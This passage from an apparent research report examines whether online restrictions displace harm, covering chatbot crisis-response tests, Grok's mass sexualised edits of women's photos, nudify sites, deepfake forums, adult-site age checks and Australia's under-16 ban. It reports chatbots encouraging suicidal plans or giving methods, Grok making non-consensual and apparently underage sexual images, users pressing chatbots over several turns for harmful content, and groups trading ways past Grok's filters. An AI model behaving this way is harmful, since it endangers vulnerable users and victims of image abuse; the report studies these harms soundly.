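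Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the chatbot's replies, flagging nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour. The harmful kinds included shaming the user, playing down the danger, agreeing with harmful beliefs and encouraging a plan. One reply could receive several flags.

| Product | Harmful flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (average of three characters) | 16.1 | 88% |
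| Replika | 12.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% |

The four companion configurations averaged 15.1 flags, and the general assistants averaged 5.0. Without xAI's Grok, the other three assistants averaged about 2.7.

The products differed most when the fictional users were at greatest risk. When users were thinking about suicide but had no plan, Replika averaged twice as many flags as GPT-5.5 (6.0 against 3.0). When they were planning it, Replika averaged about 14 times as many (18.0 against 1.3). Grok also got worse, with at least five flags in every planning conversation. Some of this change may come from the judge, which could be more sensitive when users' messages are more explicit.

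Chatbots that recognised a crisis didn't always respond safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still had one of the worst records. The companion apps often responded without judgement but rarely directed the user to help. At the planning stage, 18% of their conversations included any crisis referral, compared with 97% for the general assistants.

The effect of displacement therefore depends on which product users leave and which they move to. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Replika raises the number of flags per conversation from 2.1 to 12.0, nearly six times as many, while moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 lowers it by a third. Moving from Character.AI to ChatGPT lowers it from 16.1 to 2.1, a drop of 87%, so some teenagers who lost their Character.AI chats may have moved to a product that is safer in a crisis. The Character.AI scores describe the service that adults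 get, as do teenagers who lie about their age.

These ratios compare numbers of flags, not deaths or suicide attempts, and the total counts every flag equally. Most of GPT-5.5's flags before the planning stage were for substituting itself for human contact, and it received none at either stage for providing harmful methods. The companion apps averaged about 0.9 flags for methods per planning conversation. The gap in actual harm could therefore be wider than the gap in total flags, or narrower if people seldom act on what a chatbot tells them.

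The scoring also has limits. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but they did not check the judge's labels against the conversations. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.5, so the scores could be biased toward GPT-5.5, although Claude still scored better. All the fictional users live in Singapore, and some of their language may be harder for models trained mainly on American or European text.

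A Canadian study also found large differences between general assistants. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) pressed four chatbots over several turns for harmful content, covering six kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian law. They succeeded in 67% of attempts with Gemini's consumer app, 38% with ChatGPT's and 5% with Meta AI. According to their summary, Claude refused every version of the request. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude ranked in the same order in MIRROR-Eval. These rates are more relevant to a determined user who tries one product after another than to someone who mentions despair in passing.

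Even if ChatGPT is safer than a companion app, it may still be unsafe. Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe as mental-health support for teenagers. Before the October 2026 test, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated Claude a moderate risk, ChatGPT a high risk and Grok unacceptable.

Specialist apps vary just as much. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers five AI therapy apps and rates one of the most popular an unacceptable risk, but it also identifies a safer design. When the institute evaluated apps made for teenagers, it found that an explicit disclosure could lead to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. A teenager who left ChatGPT for an app like that might be better protected.

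### How many people switch

Much less is known about how many people make these moves. When routing began, paying users filled Reddit threads with complaints. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Users were annoyed that they couldn't turn off the routing and often couldn't tell when it had happened. Nield doesn't say how many cancelled their subscriptions, and an angry post is weak evidence that its author left.

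ChatGPT grew from more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion in September 2026, so the safeguards didn't drive away enough users to shrink it. But only about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and all of them could have left without visibly affecting the total. Finding out whether they left would require usage figures for that group.

Steel and colleagues assert, but did not measure, that a chatbot which refuses too much will lose users to one that refuses less. This is plausible, particularly for people whose harmless questions it refuses. Also, a distressed user who gets a careful answer from a different model has a very different experience from a user who gets no answer.

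Other chatbots are readily available to ChatGPT users. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots and 40% of all respondents named ChatGPT, so many had used a chatbot but did not name ChatGPT. Liao and colleagues cite a figure of 17.8% for Grok's share of the US chatbot market in January 2026. These figures don't measure how many people use more than one assistant, which matters because someone who already has two apps can take a difficult conversation to the other one without installing anything.

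Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. Economists used the block as a natural experiment to study what some people did when they lost ChatGPT completely. They compared software developers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Study | Effect on Italian developers | Evidence of circumvention |
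|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Output down about 50% for two working days, then back to normal | Significant rise in use of tools that bypass blocks |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | No overall change for experienced developers; more output from less experienced ones | "Tentative" |
| *Beyond Code*, 2025 | Productivity down 8.7% immediately after the block | VPN searches rose, then fell back when the block ended |

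The well-known 50% figure from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is based on a narrow measure, the chance that a developer published a new software release on a given day, which was normally about 2.4%. The paper's broader measures of output showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 developers and found no overall drop. *Beyond Code* (2025) did find a drop, but a much smaller one.

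The studies agree more about circumvention. Search interest in VPNs rose during the block, which suggests that some Italians tried to regain access to ChatGPT instead of switching to another chatbot. But the search data cover everyone online in Italy, and none of the three results measures how many people switched. Claude and Google's Bard had launched only a few weeks earlier, so ChatGPT had few established rivals. Users who lose access today have many more alternatives. Developers who want help with code may also behave quite differently from people in distress.

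### People who stop talking

Some distressed users may stop talking about suicide with ChatGPT without switching to another product. An anonymous post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation*, argues that someone who repeatedly gets prohibitions and generic crisis numbers may learn not to raise the subject with the chatbot. The conversation then looks safe in the company's records, while the person is left to cope alone. Stopping could harm that person more than talking to ChatGPT as it was before the safeguards changed.

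The post contains no data and is aimed at refusals that offer nothing else. MIRROR-Eval offers some evidence that a chatbot can be both safer and more supportive. Before the planning stage, the general assistants averaged 11.3 instances of non-judgemental listening per conversation, compared with 6.8 for the companion apps. But the fictional users had to complete all 20 turns, so the test can't measure whether real people would close the app early.

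Parental alerts could also discourage teenagers from speaking openly. In one of the institute's tests, which used a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and then faced a worried parent might not confide in a chatbot again. The outcome could still be good if the alert serves its purpose and the parent gets help for the teenager in time.

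OpenAI is best placed to measure how often safeguards lead people to stop talking. It could compare conversations just above the threshold for routing with similar ones just below it, and see how many users in each group leave at once, return later or follow a link to a crisis service. Learning what happened to those who left would again require a panel of volunteers.

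## Grok, open image models and sexual deepfakes

Whereas Character.AI and OpenAI took something away from their users, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its users something new. In the last days of 2025, its chatbot, Grok, began producing sexualised edits of women's photographs on a huge scale for anyone who asked, publicly on X, the social network xAI owns. Websites that make such images, known as "nudify" sites, had existed for years. If people used whatever tool was available, Grok should have drawn users away from those sites and left the total number of images roughly unchanged. The episode therefore tests the displacement argument when a tool is added, and X's later restrictions test it in the more usual case, when a tool is restricted.

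### How many images Grok made

Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a picture. In late December, users began replying to women's photos with requests to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

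Three analyses estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one 24-hour period for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

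| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million (41%) | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men and children | 3.0 million (65%) | 273,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

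These figures agree fairly well, given that the CCDH used the broadest definition, which included anyone in swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it comes from only 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of the totals counts victims. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that adult content creators asking Grok to undress their own pictures to get attention made up a sizable part of what was visible by the second week. Still, the increase on X is beyond doubt. Even if every Grok image from the nine days before 31 December had been sexual, the next nine days would still have produced about 1.5 million more sexual ones.

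### Whether the images were additional

An increase on X could still come from users switching from other tools. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the London-based research group ISD, found 181 websites that let users make sexual images from photos of real people. The ten largest received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 1.8 million a day. If each of Grok's 200,000 daily images had replaced one visit, traffic to those ten sites would have fallen by around 11% in early January. A fall that size should show up in daily figures, but ISD gives only the three-month total, and no one has published the daily comparison.

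An earlier count can't fill the gap because it isn't comparable with ISD's. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's ten sites averaged about 54 million a month. But ISD chose its sites differently and included face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards, so the higher figure doesn't establish growth.

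Many people using Grok wanted an image of a woman in a bikini or a transparent top, which is milder than what nudify sites sell, and they wanted it posted under her own photo. ISD concluded that many requesters were trying to humiliate the woman in front of an audience. A private website doesn't provide that audience, so it was a poor substitute even before Grok.

The surge also involved many people, not only a small group of obsessive users. The *Flash Report* by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that about 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each. The true average was higher because the sample missed some of these users' requests.

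Cost and age checks had not been keeping these people off the nudify sites either. Most of the sites offer a few free images, and of the 163 that ISD could reach from the UK, only two verified that users were adults. An X user could have found one through a search engine in a minute or two. Yet many made their first visible requests only when the tool appeared in their feed, which suggests that most of Grok's images would not otherwise have been made.

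Publicity increased along with availability. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would already "remove her clothes" in public on X, at least seven months before the practice became a craze. Musk's post and the sight of other people's requests probably contributed as much to the rise as the tool itself, and a company that added the same feature quietly might see a much smaller rise.

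### What the restrictions changed

X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January (according to Conger and colleagues) or 9 January (according to ISD). On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated its earlier analysis around the time of that announcement, and ISD tracked posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance until the end of March.

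| Date | What researchers measured on X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 30 December | All Grok images | 311,762 |
| 31 December to 8 January | All Grok images | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December to 1 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | About half |
| 13 to 14 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Late December to 11 January | Requests to alter women's appearance | More than 214,000 |
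| February | Requests to alter women's appearance | More than 33,000 |
| March | Requests to alter women's appearance | More than 15,000 |

No public image count covers the days between the two restrictions. The New York Times said only that the paywall reduced the number significantly. The share of revealing images had already fallen by the time X announced the second restriction, so the paywall, or filters that X had not yet announced, probably caused much of the decline.

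Requests fell from about 15,000 a day at the peak to about 500 a day in March. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since most crazes fade, and Indicator had predicted in January that the requests would "peter out" as the trend passed. The effect of the restrictions is clearer for the requests that continued, because ISD found that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. In the first week, though, Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

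### Where the demand could go next

The nearest alternative to Grok's account on X was Grok's own app and website, which the January restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics found that Grok would produce full nudity and sexual acts there. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors. Euronews (2026) reported from the same research that an overwhelming majority of the users' Grok content sampled in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity.

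Someone who moved from X to the app could therefore make a more explicit image, but Grok would no longer post it under the victim's photo. Relative harm could be above or below 1, depending on whether the user shared the image. A nude image that circulates at a school may do far more harm than a bikini edit on X, while one that nobody else sees probably does less.

Website traffic shows no obvious shift in that direction. Visits to Grok's site rose 15.8% from December to January, according to Aigazine's *Gemini leads GenAI traffic growth*, but two rival chatbots grew faster, and neither had just restricted a popular image feature. The figure excludes the app and counts visits for any purpose, so it could easily hide a move by tens of thousands of users.

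In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made an undressed image, or which app was best, and Grok replying with names and links to nudify services. Patane couldn't tell whether these users wanted a tool or were advertising one, and gives no numbers. ISD's traffic data suggest that links on X bring these services only a small share of their visits. They led to 1.3 million visits to the ten largest sites in three months, or 0.8% of those sites' traffic. However, people who saw a name on X and typed it in themselves would count as direct visitors, and direct visits made up more than half of the total.

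Other general-purpose chatbots were a third option. Indicator cites a Wired investigation that found people misusing Google's and OpenAI's products in the same way, but nobody has measured whether that misuse rose after 9 January. Most of the switching would show up in three sets of data from December to February: daily visits to nudify sites, daily image requests in Grok's app, and refusal counts at the other large chatbots. The chatbot companies hold the last two.

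### Models that nobody can recall

X could change Grok for every user at once because Grok runs on xAI's computers. The developer of an open-weight image model can't do this once people have downloaded the model, because their copies run on their own machines and a later, safer version doesn't replace them.

In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2 of its open-weight image model, Stable Diffusion. The company had filtered sexual content out of the training images, so the model was bad at drawing nude bodies. Users complained that the filter had also spoiled ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it in version 2.1 about two weeks later. Anyone who disliked either version could easily keep using version 1.5. There is no reliable count of how many did, so the displacement share is unknown.

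Even when users adopt a model trained on filtered data, the protection may not last. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on a large anonymous forum where people request sexual deepfakes. It identified 24,105 such images and videos over 41 days from late January 2026, and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each one. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to a single newer open-weight model. The model's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but one person can retrain it to restore the ability to make sexual deepfakes, then share the retrained version with others.

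The Stable Diffusion family made about 42% of the fully synthetic images on the same board. The count doesn't separate version 2 from the others. The researchers began collecting images two weeks after X's second restriction, so their data can't show whether anyone switched from Grok.

A company or regulator can close a sharing site. Civitai was the main public library for small add-on files that let an image model reproduce one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of these files, mostly on Civitai, downloaded just under 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women.

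In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 of them had moved to Hugging Face, another large model library, whose rules also prohibit sexual images of people who haven't consented. That is roughly one in seven of the 35,000, which suggests that most did not quickly reappear on the most obvious alternative site. But this count doesn't show how much each model was used. If the 5,000 included the most popular models, they could account for most of the images. Copies downloaded before the ban also still worked.

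Cui and colleagues found many of the rest. Nearly all the sexual add-on models that people shared on the forum came through one archive, which keeps copies of models that other sites have removed. Of those on the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available, so a determined user could still get hundreds of them. The survival rate for banned models in general may be different, because the researchers started from links that forum users were sharing, and a model that vanished completely would leave no working link.

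Civitai's ban probably helped private individuals less than it helped celebrities. Of the sexual add-on models that reproduced a specific person, 98.6% depicted famous women. But 56% of the deepfakes on the forum showed people who weren't famous, because newer tools can work from a single photo and don't need an add-on model for each victim.

### After the largest deepfake site closed

MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. It closed in early May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a natural experiment and looked for effects on three other forums.

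They compared each forum's deepfake section with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend since November 2024. They used this mix to predict how much people would have posted in the deepfake section without the closure and the new law. The estimated effect is the gap between that prediction and the actual number of posts over the next 23 weeks. To check whether the gap was due to chance, they repeated the analysis on the other sections and looked at whether any diverged as sharply from its prediction.

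| Section | Posts per week, compared with prediction | New contributors per week | Sharper change than in all comparison sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum, requests | +3,294 | Not known | Yes |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | Not reported | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | Not reported | No |

Cui and colleagues also studied the anonymous forum. The forum had few comparison sections, so its result is the least statistically certain, and it had also been offline for eleven days in April. The rise on Site A began in March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users there may have been anticipating the US law or reacting to a British one.

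Their data support the conclusion that deepfake posting did not fall, but give weaker support to the idea that MrDeepfakes' users caused the rise. In its whole existence MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts from 1,880 contributors, an average of fewer than 200 posts a week. The increase on Site A alone was more than three times that. Even if every contributor had moved and kept posting at the same rate, something else must have produced most of the growth. Better and cheaper AI tools are the obvious candidate.

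The study also counts posters but not viewers. Hobbyists who make deepfakes have a strong reason to find another forum, but visitors who found MrDeepfakes through a search engine may never have looked for a replacement, and no one has tracked them. A later closure could provide a better test. Bradbury (2026), in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, reports that prosecutors took the sites offline in September, cutting off access to videos of some 1,200 people.

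### Casual users, committed users and go-betweens

The Grok craze annoyed committed users. Indicator quotes a member of a Telegram group that traded tips for getting past Grok's filters, who complained that the public requests would ruin things and "should be done in private groups". Such users treat a restriction as a technical problem to solve, as do the most active members of communities that a platform has banned. If Grok stops working, they can install an open-weight model.

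The people who typed a request under a stranger's photo on New Year's Day had shown no such determination. Even the heaviest users don't look like specialists who joined X for that purpose. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that 14 of the 20 most prolific had accounts from before 2025. Having to leave X, find another site and perhaps pay may be enough to deter users like these.

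Skilled users make images for unskilled ones, which blurs the division between the two groups. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, most requesters couldn't make the images themselves. They posted a photo and waited for one of a small number of "wizards" to make the image. The most prolific wizard made 780 items. Requests for images of people who weren't famous outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can therefore ask someone who has the software instead of installing it himself.

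Nudify sites do the same thing commercially. ISD reports that they typically run open-weight models behind a simple upload page. These sites are probably the most important way that open weights increase displacement, because few casual users will ever download a model, but the sites are almost as easy to use as Grok was.

These go-betweens are easier to disrupt than the models. ISD found that one company handled web traffic for 58% of the 181 sites, and two companies together handled about three quarters. Nudify apps that appeared in searches of Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026 no longer appeared by June. Site operators can switch suppliers quickly, so action by one company may only move them to another. This is one argument for rules that cover every provider, such as the EU ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break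 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

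## Adult websites and Australian social media: removals and age checks

Researchers have much better traffic records for ordinary pornography sites than for nudify sites. Economists have counted visits before and after the largest pornography site deleted most of its videos. Other researchers have tracked individual computers and phones as that site blocked access from entire US states.

### Pornhub deletes most of its videos

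In December 2020 the New York Times accused Pornhub, the world's largest pornography site, of hosting child abuse material and videos of people who had not consented. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for its owner, MindGeek, which has since renamed itself Aylo. Pornhub then removed every video whose uploader it had not verified, which cut its library by 79%, from 13.8 million videos on 9 December to 2.9 million a week later. This was a drastic move to a safer default, though visitors could still use the site. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept their libraries almost unchanged.

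Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, used this sudden change as a natural experiment. They took data on daily visits to 48 free adult video sites in eight countries from Similarweb, a web analytics company. Because web traffic also changes with holidays and seasons, they compared the adult sites with about 300 others, such as news, film and social media sites. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at the affected sites over the same weeks. If visits to Pornhub fell by 45% while visits to the comparison sites fell by 5%, the estimated effect of the purge would be a drop of roughly 40%.

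The paper's headline estimate is that MindGeek's sites lost 41% of their visits within a month, with estimates ranging from 37% to 51% depending on the statistical model. Rivals grew more gradually, by 1.3% to 1.4% a week. A January 2025 presentation by Madio and colleagues also gives the changes as numbers of visits.

| Sites | Change in visits | Change in daily visits |
|---|---|---|
| MindGeek's sites, within a month | −41% | −25 to −28 million |
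| Three large mainstream rivals, over six months | +10% | +27 to +43 million |
| Smaller "fringe" sites, over six months | +55% | +6 to +7 million |

Mainstream rivals accounted for roughly four fifths or more of the growth in visits. The fringe sites' percentage increases look large because those sites started from a small base.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. If 27 million extra visits were a 10% rise, the three rivals must have had at least 270 million a day before the purge. MindGeek's loss implies that its sites had only 60 to 70 million a day, and it was the largest group in the industry. If the 10% figure is right, the mainstream rivals gained far fewer visits than the presentation reports, and fringe sites took a larger share. It is therefore safer to conclude that both groups grew than to rely on any particular split between them.

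The rivals' combined gain is also larger than MindGeek's loss, so these figures can't show what share of the lost traffic moved to rivals. Someone who used to find a video in one visit to Pornhub may have tried three other sites to find something similar, and adult sites may have been growing for other reasons. Still, the figures show little sign that many people gave up looking.

Search engines made it easier for users to switch sites. After the purge, adult sites received more of their visits from search engines and from aggregators, which list videos hosted elsewhere. A person looking for a type of video that Pornhub had deleted could search for it without knowing the name of any fringe site. MindGeek responded by filing copyright complaints to get rivals' pages removed from search results.

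Viewers moved to other sites more readily than videos did. The 10.9 million videos that Pornhub deleted didn't reappear in bulk on XVideos or XNXX, unless a similar number of older videos disappeared from those sites at the same time. XVideos had about 9.75 million videos both before the purge and the following June, and XNXX went from 8.8 million to 8.7 million. There is no such count for fringe sites.

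Much of the harm from an abusive video falls on the person in it and depends on whether people can still find and watch it. A viewer who switched to XVideos would usually have watched a different video there. Pornhub deleted videos based on the uploader's status, so the purge removed an unknown number of lawful videos along with the abusive ones. Most of the visits that moved may not have involved an abusive video on either site.

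Among the sites users switched to, XVideos and XNXX had not removed their unverified videos, and Madio and colleagues describe the fringe sites as mostly pirated and often malicious. But in 2024 the EU designated XNXX a "very large online platform", a category with extra legal duties. Madio and colleagues attribute the designation to the traffic XNXX gained from the purge.

### Age checks in American states

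Louisiana began requiring adult sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Visitors usually have to upload an identity document or give credit card details. Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in almost all of these states. XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws and remained available there.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured what people did next, using records from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The devices' owners had joined a panel run by Comscore, an audience measurement company, and installed software that logs which sites they visit and for how long. Comscore takes each device's home area from its owner's registration details, so it still records a Texas user as being from Texas when a VPN makes the device appear to be in another state.

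The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on Pornhub having blocked different states at different times. For example, Pornhub blocked Texas on 14 March 2024. Brown and colleagues compared Texan devices, from 16 weeks before that date to eight weeks after it, with devices in states that Pornhub had not blocked during those weeks. They did the same for 14 other states and pooled the results. A national holiday or a popular new website would affect blocked and unblocked states alike, so the comparison removes its effect. Another cause could explain the pattern only if it reached each state at about the same time as that state's block, and the blocks were spread over almost two years.

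The method assumes that without the blocks, both groups would have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' use of adult sites had moved almost in parallel before the blocks. In the second month afterwards, time on Pornhub was down 54% in the affected states compared with the others, while time on XVideos was up 33% and on XNXX 20%. Total time across all adult sites fell by 8%.

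Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most-used adult sites into those that restricted access and those that never did, to see where the time went.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours | Share of time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | About 50 | Not applicable |
| Continued on complying sites, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | About 30 | 59% |
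| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 0.49 | About 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | About 10 | 21% |

The last column is the one to use for displacement. About half of the original time was on sites that restricted nothing, so those hours had no reason to move. The affected use is the 2.39 minutes a week on complying sites, and the displacement share is 0.49 divided by 2.39, or 21%. The same amount stopped, and the remaining 59% was circumvention. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

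As many hours of use moved to other sites as stopped altogether, and the hours that continued through a VPN did as much harm as before. The blocks therefore reduced total harm unless an hour on the other sites did more than twice as much harm as an hour on the blocked ones.

An hour on XVideos is probably about as harmful to a teenager as an hour on Pornhub, so the blocks would reduce that harm somewhat if teenagers behaved like the adults in the panel. For people filmed without consent, an hour of viewing on a rival site could be more harmful than an hour on Pornhub, because Pornhub had verified its uploaders since 2020 and some of its rivals may not have. Brown and colleagues make no claim about whether less viewing made anyone better off.

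They found that nearly all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, with no meaningful movement to sites outside the top 25, even though their data covered more than 200,000 adult sites. After the 2020 purge, by contrast, fringe sites grew by 55%. This is probably because the purge removed a kind of video, so anyone who wanted that kind had to search for it, whereas the age checks restricted access to particular sites while two famous competitors offered much the same videos without a check.

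The results may also differ partly because Madio and colleagues counted visits, which rise when people search through many sites, whereas Brown and colleagues counted minutes. If a later law forced XVideos and XNXX to comply, their visitors might well turn to smaller sites. Florida and other states have sued the two sites for ignoring their laws.

### What the browsing records leave out

The panel contains only adults, although the laws exist to protect children. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about minors and found mixed results. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their total time by less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws would have less effect on them. But the drop was larger on home computers in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children gave up more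 easily. In every group the study examined, total time fell by 15% or less.

The figures also measure hours, not people, and a minority of devices account for most of the hours. Two thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week, the middle third about two minutes, and the lightest third eight seconds, so the heaviest third accounted for about 95% of the time. If all the light users had stopped, the totals would barely have changed. These users are the online counterpart of casual shoplifters. The published breakdown by type of user omits them because their starting figures were too small.

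Comscore's software doesn't record private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. This would distort the results only if the laws changed how often people browsed privately. Brown and colleagues looked at a related habit, using the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo, and found no increase. Desktop computers also make up 87% of the panel, while Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

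The 59% circumvention figure is an inference, because the data don't show when a VPN was running. Brown and colleagues attributed the time that remained on blocked sites to VPNs, but some of it may come from people looking at the page that announced the block, or from devices near a state border that the study assigned to the wrong state. When the researchers kept only devices whose state was more certain, Pornhub's drop was 60% instead of 54%, so the true figure may be a little lower. The sample also includes Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open to adults who proved their age.

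The estimate of how much use stopped may also be too high, because some of the time that adult sites lost could have gone to adult content on general platforms. The study found small and imprecise increases in time spent on TikTok and Reddit, but not on X. The combined change on these three platforms was less than half of the time that adult sites lost. Even if all of that extra time went on pornography, just over 10% of the affected use would still have stopped.

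The results cover only the two months after each block. Total time on adult sites was down 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, so the effect was still growing when the measurements ended. It could have kept growing as people got out of the habit, or shrunk as more people learned to use a VPN.

### Why searches and location data mislead

A study of Google searches found larger changes under the same laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months after a law, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, searches for the largest non-complying site were up 48%, and searches for VPN services were up 24%.

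The 51% fall and the 48% rise don't show that almost all the lost searches moved to the other site, because the two percentages have different starting points. A 48% rise for a less popular site may be far fewer searches than a 51% fall for the market leader. Google's public figures also show only relative interest, so they can't be converted into numbers of people. In Brown and colleagues' data, the time that XVideos gained was about 40% of the time that Pornhub lost.

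Searches may also exaggerate the growth in visits to the sites people switch to, because regular visitors to Pornhub can type its address or use a bookmark, while someone trying an unfamiliar site will probably look it up first. Searches can understate VPN use, since a person searches for a VPN once and may then use it every day for a year. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the big adult sites rose and fell with visits to them between 2020 and 2025. That supports using searches to judge the direction of a change, but it doesn't help much in estimating its size.

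Mistakes about users' location cause a more serious error. Google Trends and most traffic services locate users by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and shows roughly where it is. A VPN replaces that number with one from somewhere else. When a Texan reaches Pornhub through a VPN server in California, the visit is counted in California instead of Texas. Circumvention then looks like people leaving the site, and it slightly inflates traffic in the states researchers use for comparison.

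British traffic figures have the same weakness. The UK has required age checks on pornography sites since July 2025, and a drop in British visits to a site that complies combines people who stopped, people who switched to other sites and people whose VPN makes them appear to be in another country. If a site blocked the UK completely and its visitors reacted as the American panel did, a count by IP address would show that all British use had stopped, even though 59% of it was continuing on the same site.

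Adults who pass an age check stay in the British count, so a site that lets them in would show a smaller drop, but the three groups would still be mixed together. VPNs can also hide displacement, because people who leave one on disappear from the British figures for every other site they visit. Separating the groups would take a panel like Comscore's, with each member's location known independently of their internet connection.

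### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms it believed the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A platform that fails to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The companies warned that the law could push teenagers into unregulated parts of the internet.

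eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered a survey shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit (covered) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest (not covered) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
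| Used BeReal (not covered) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Use fell much less than account ownership because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in, or borrow a relative's account. About 13% of the children in the sample had an account before the law but not afterwards. Most of them (10% of the sample) still used a covered platform without their own account, and only 3% of the sample had stopped using these platforms.

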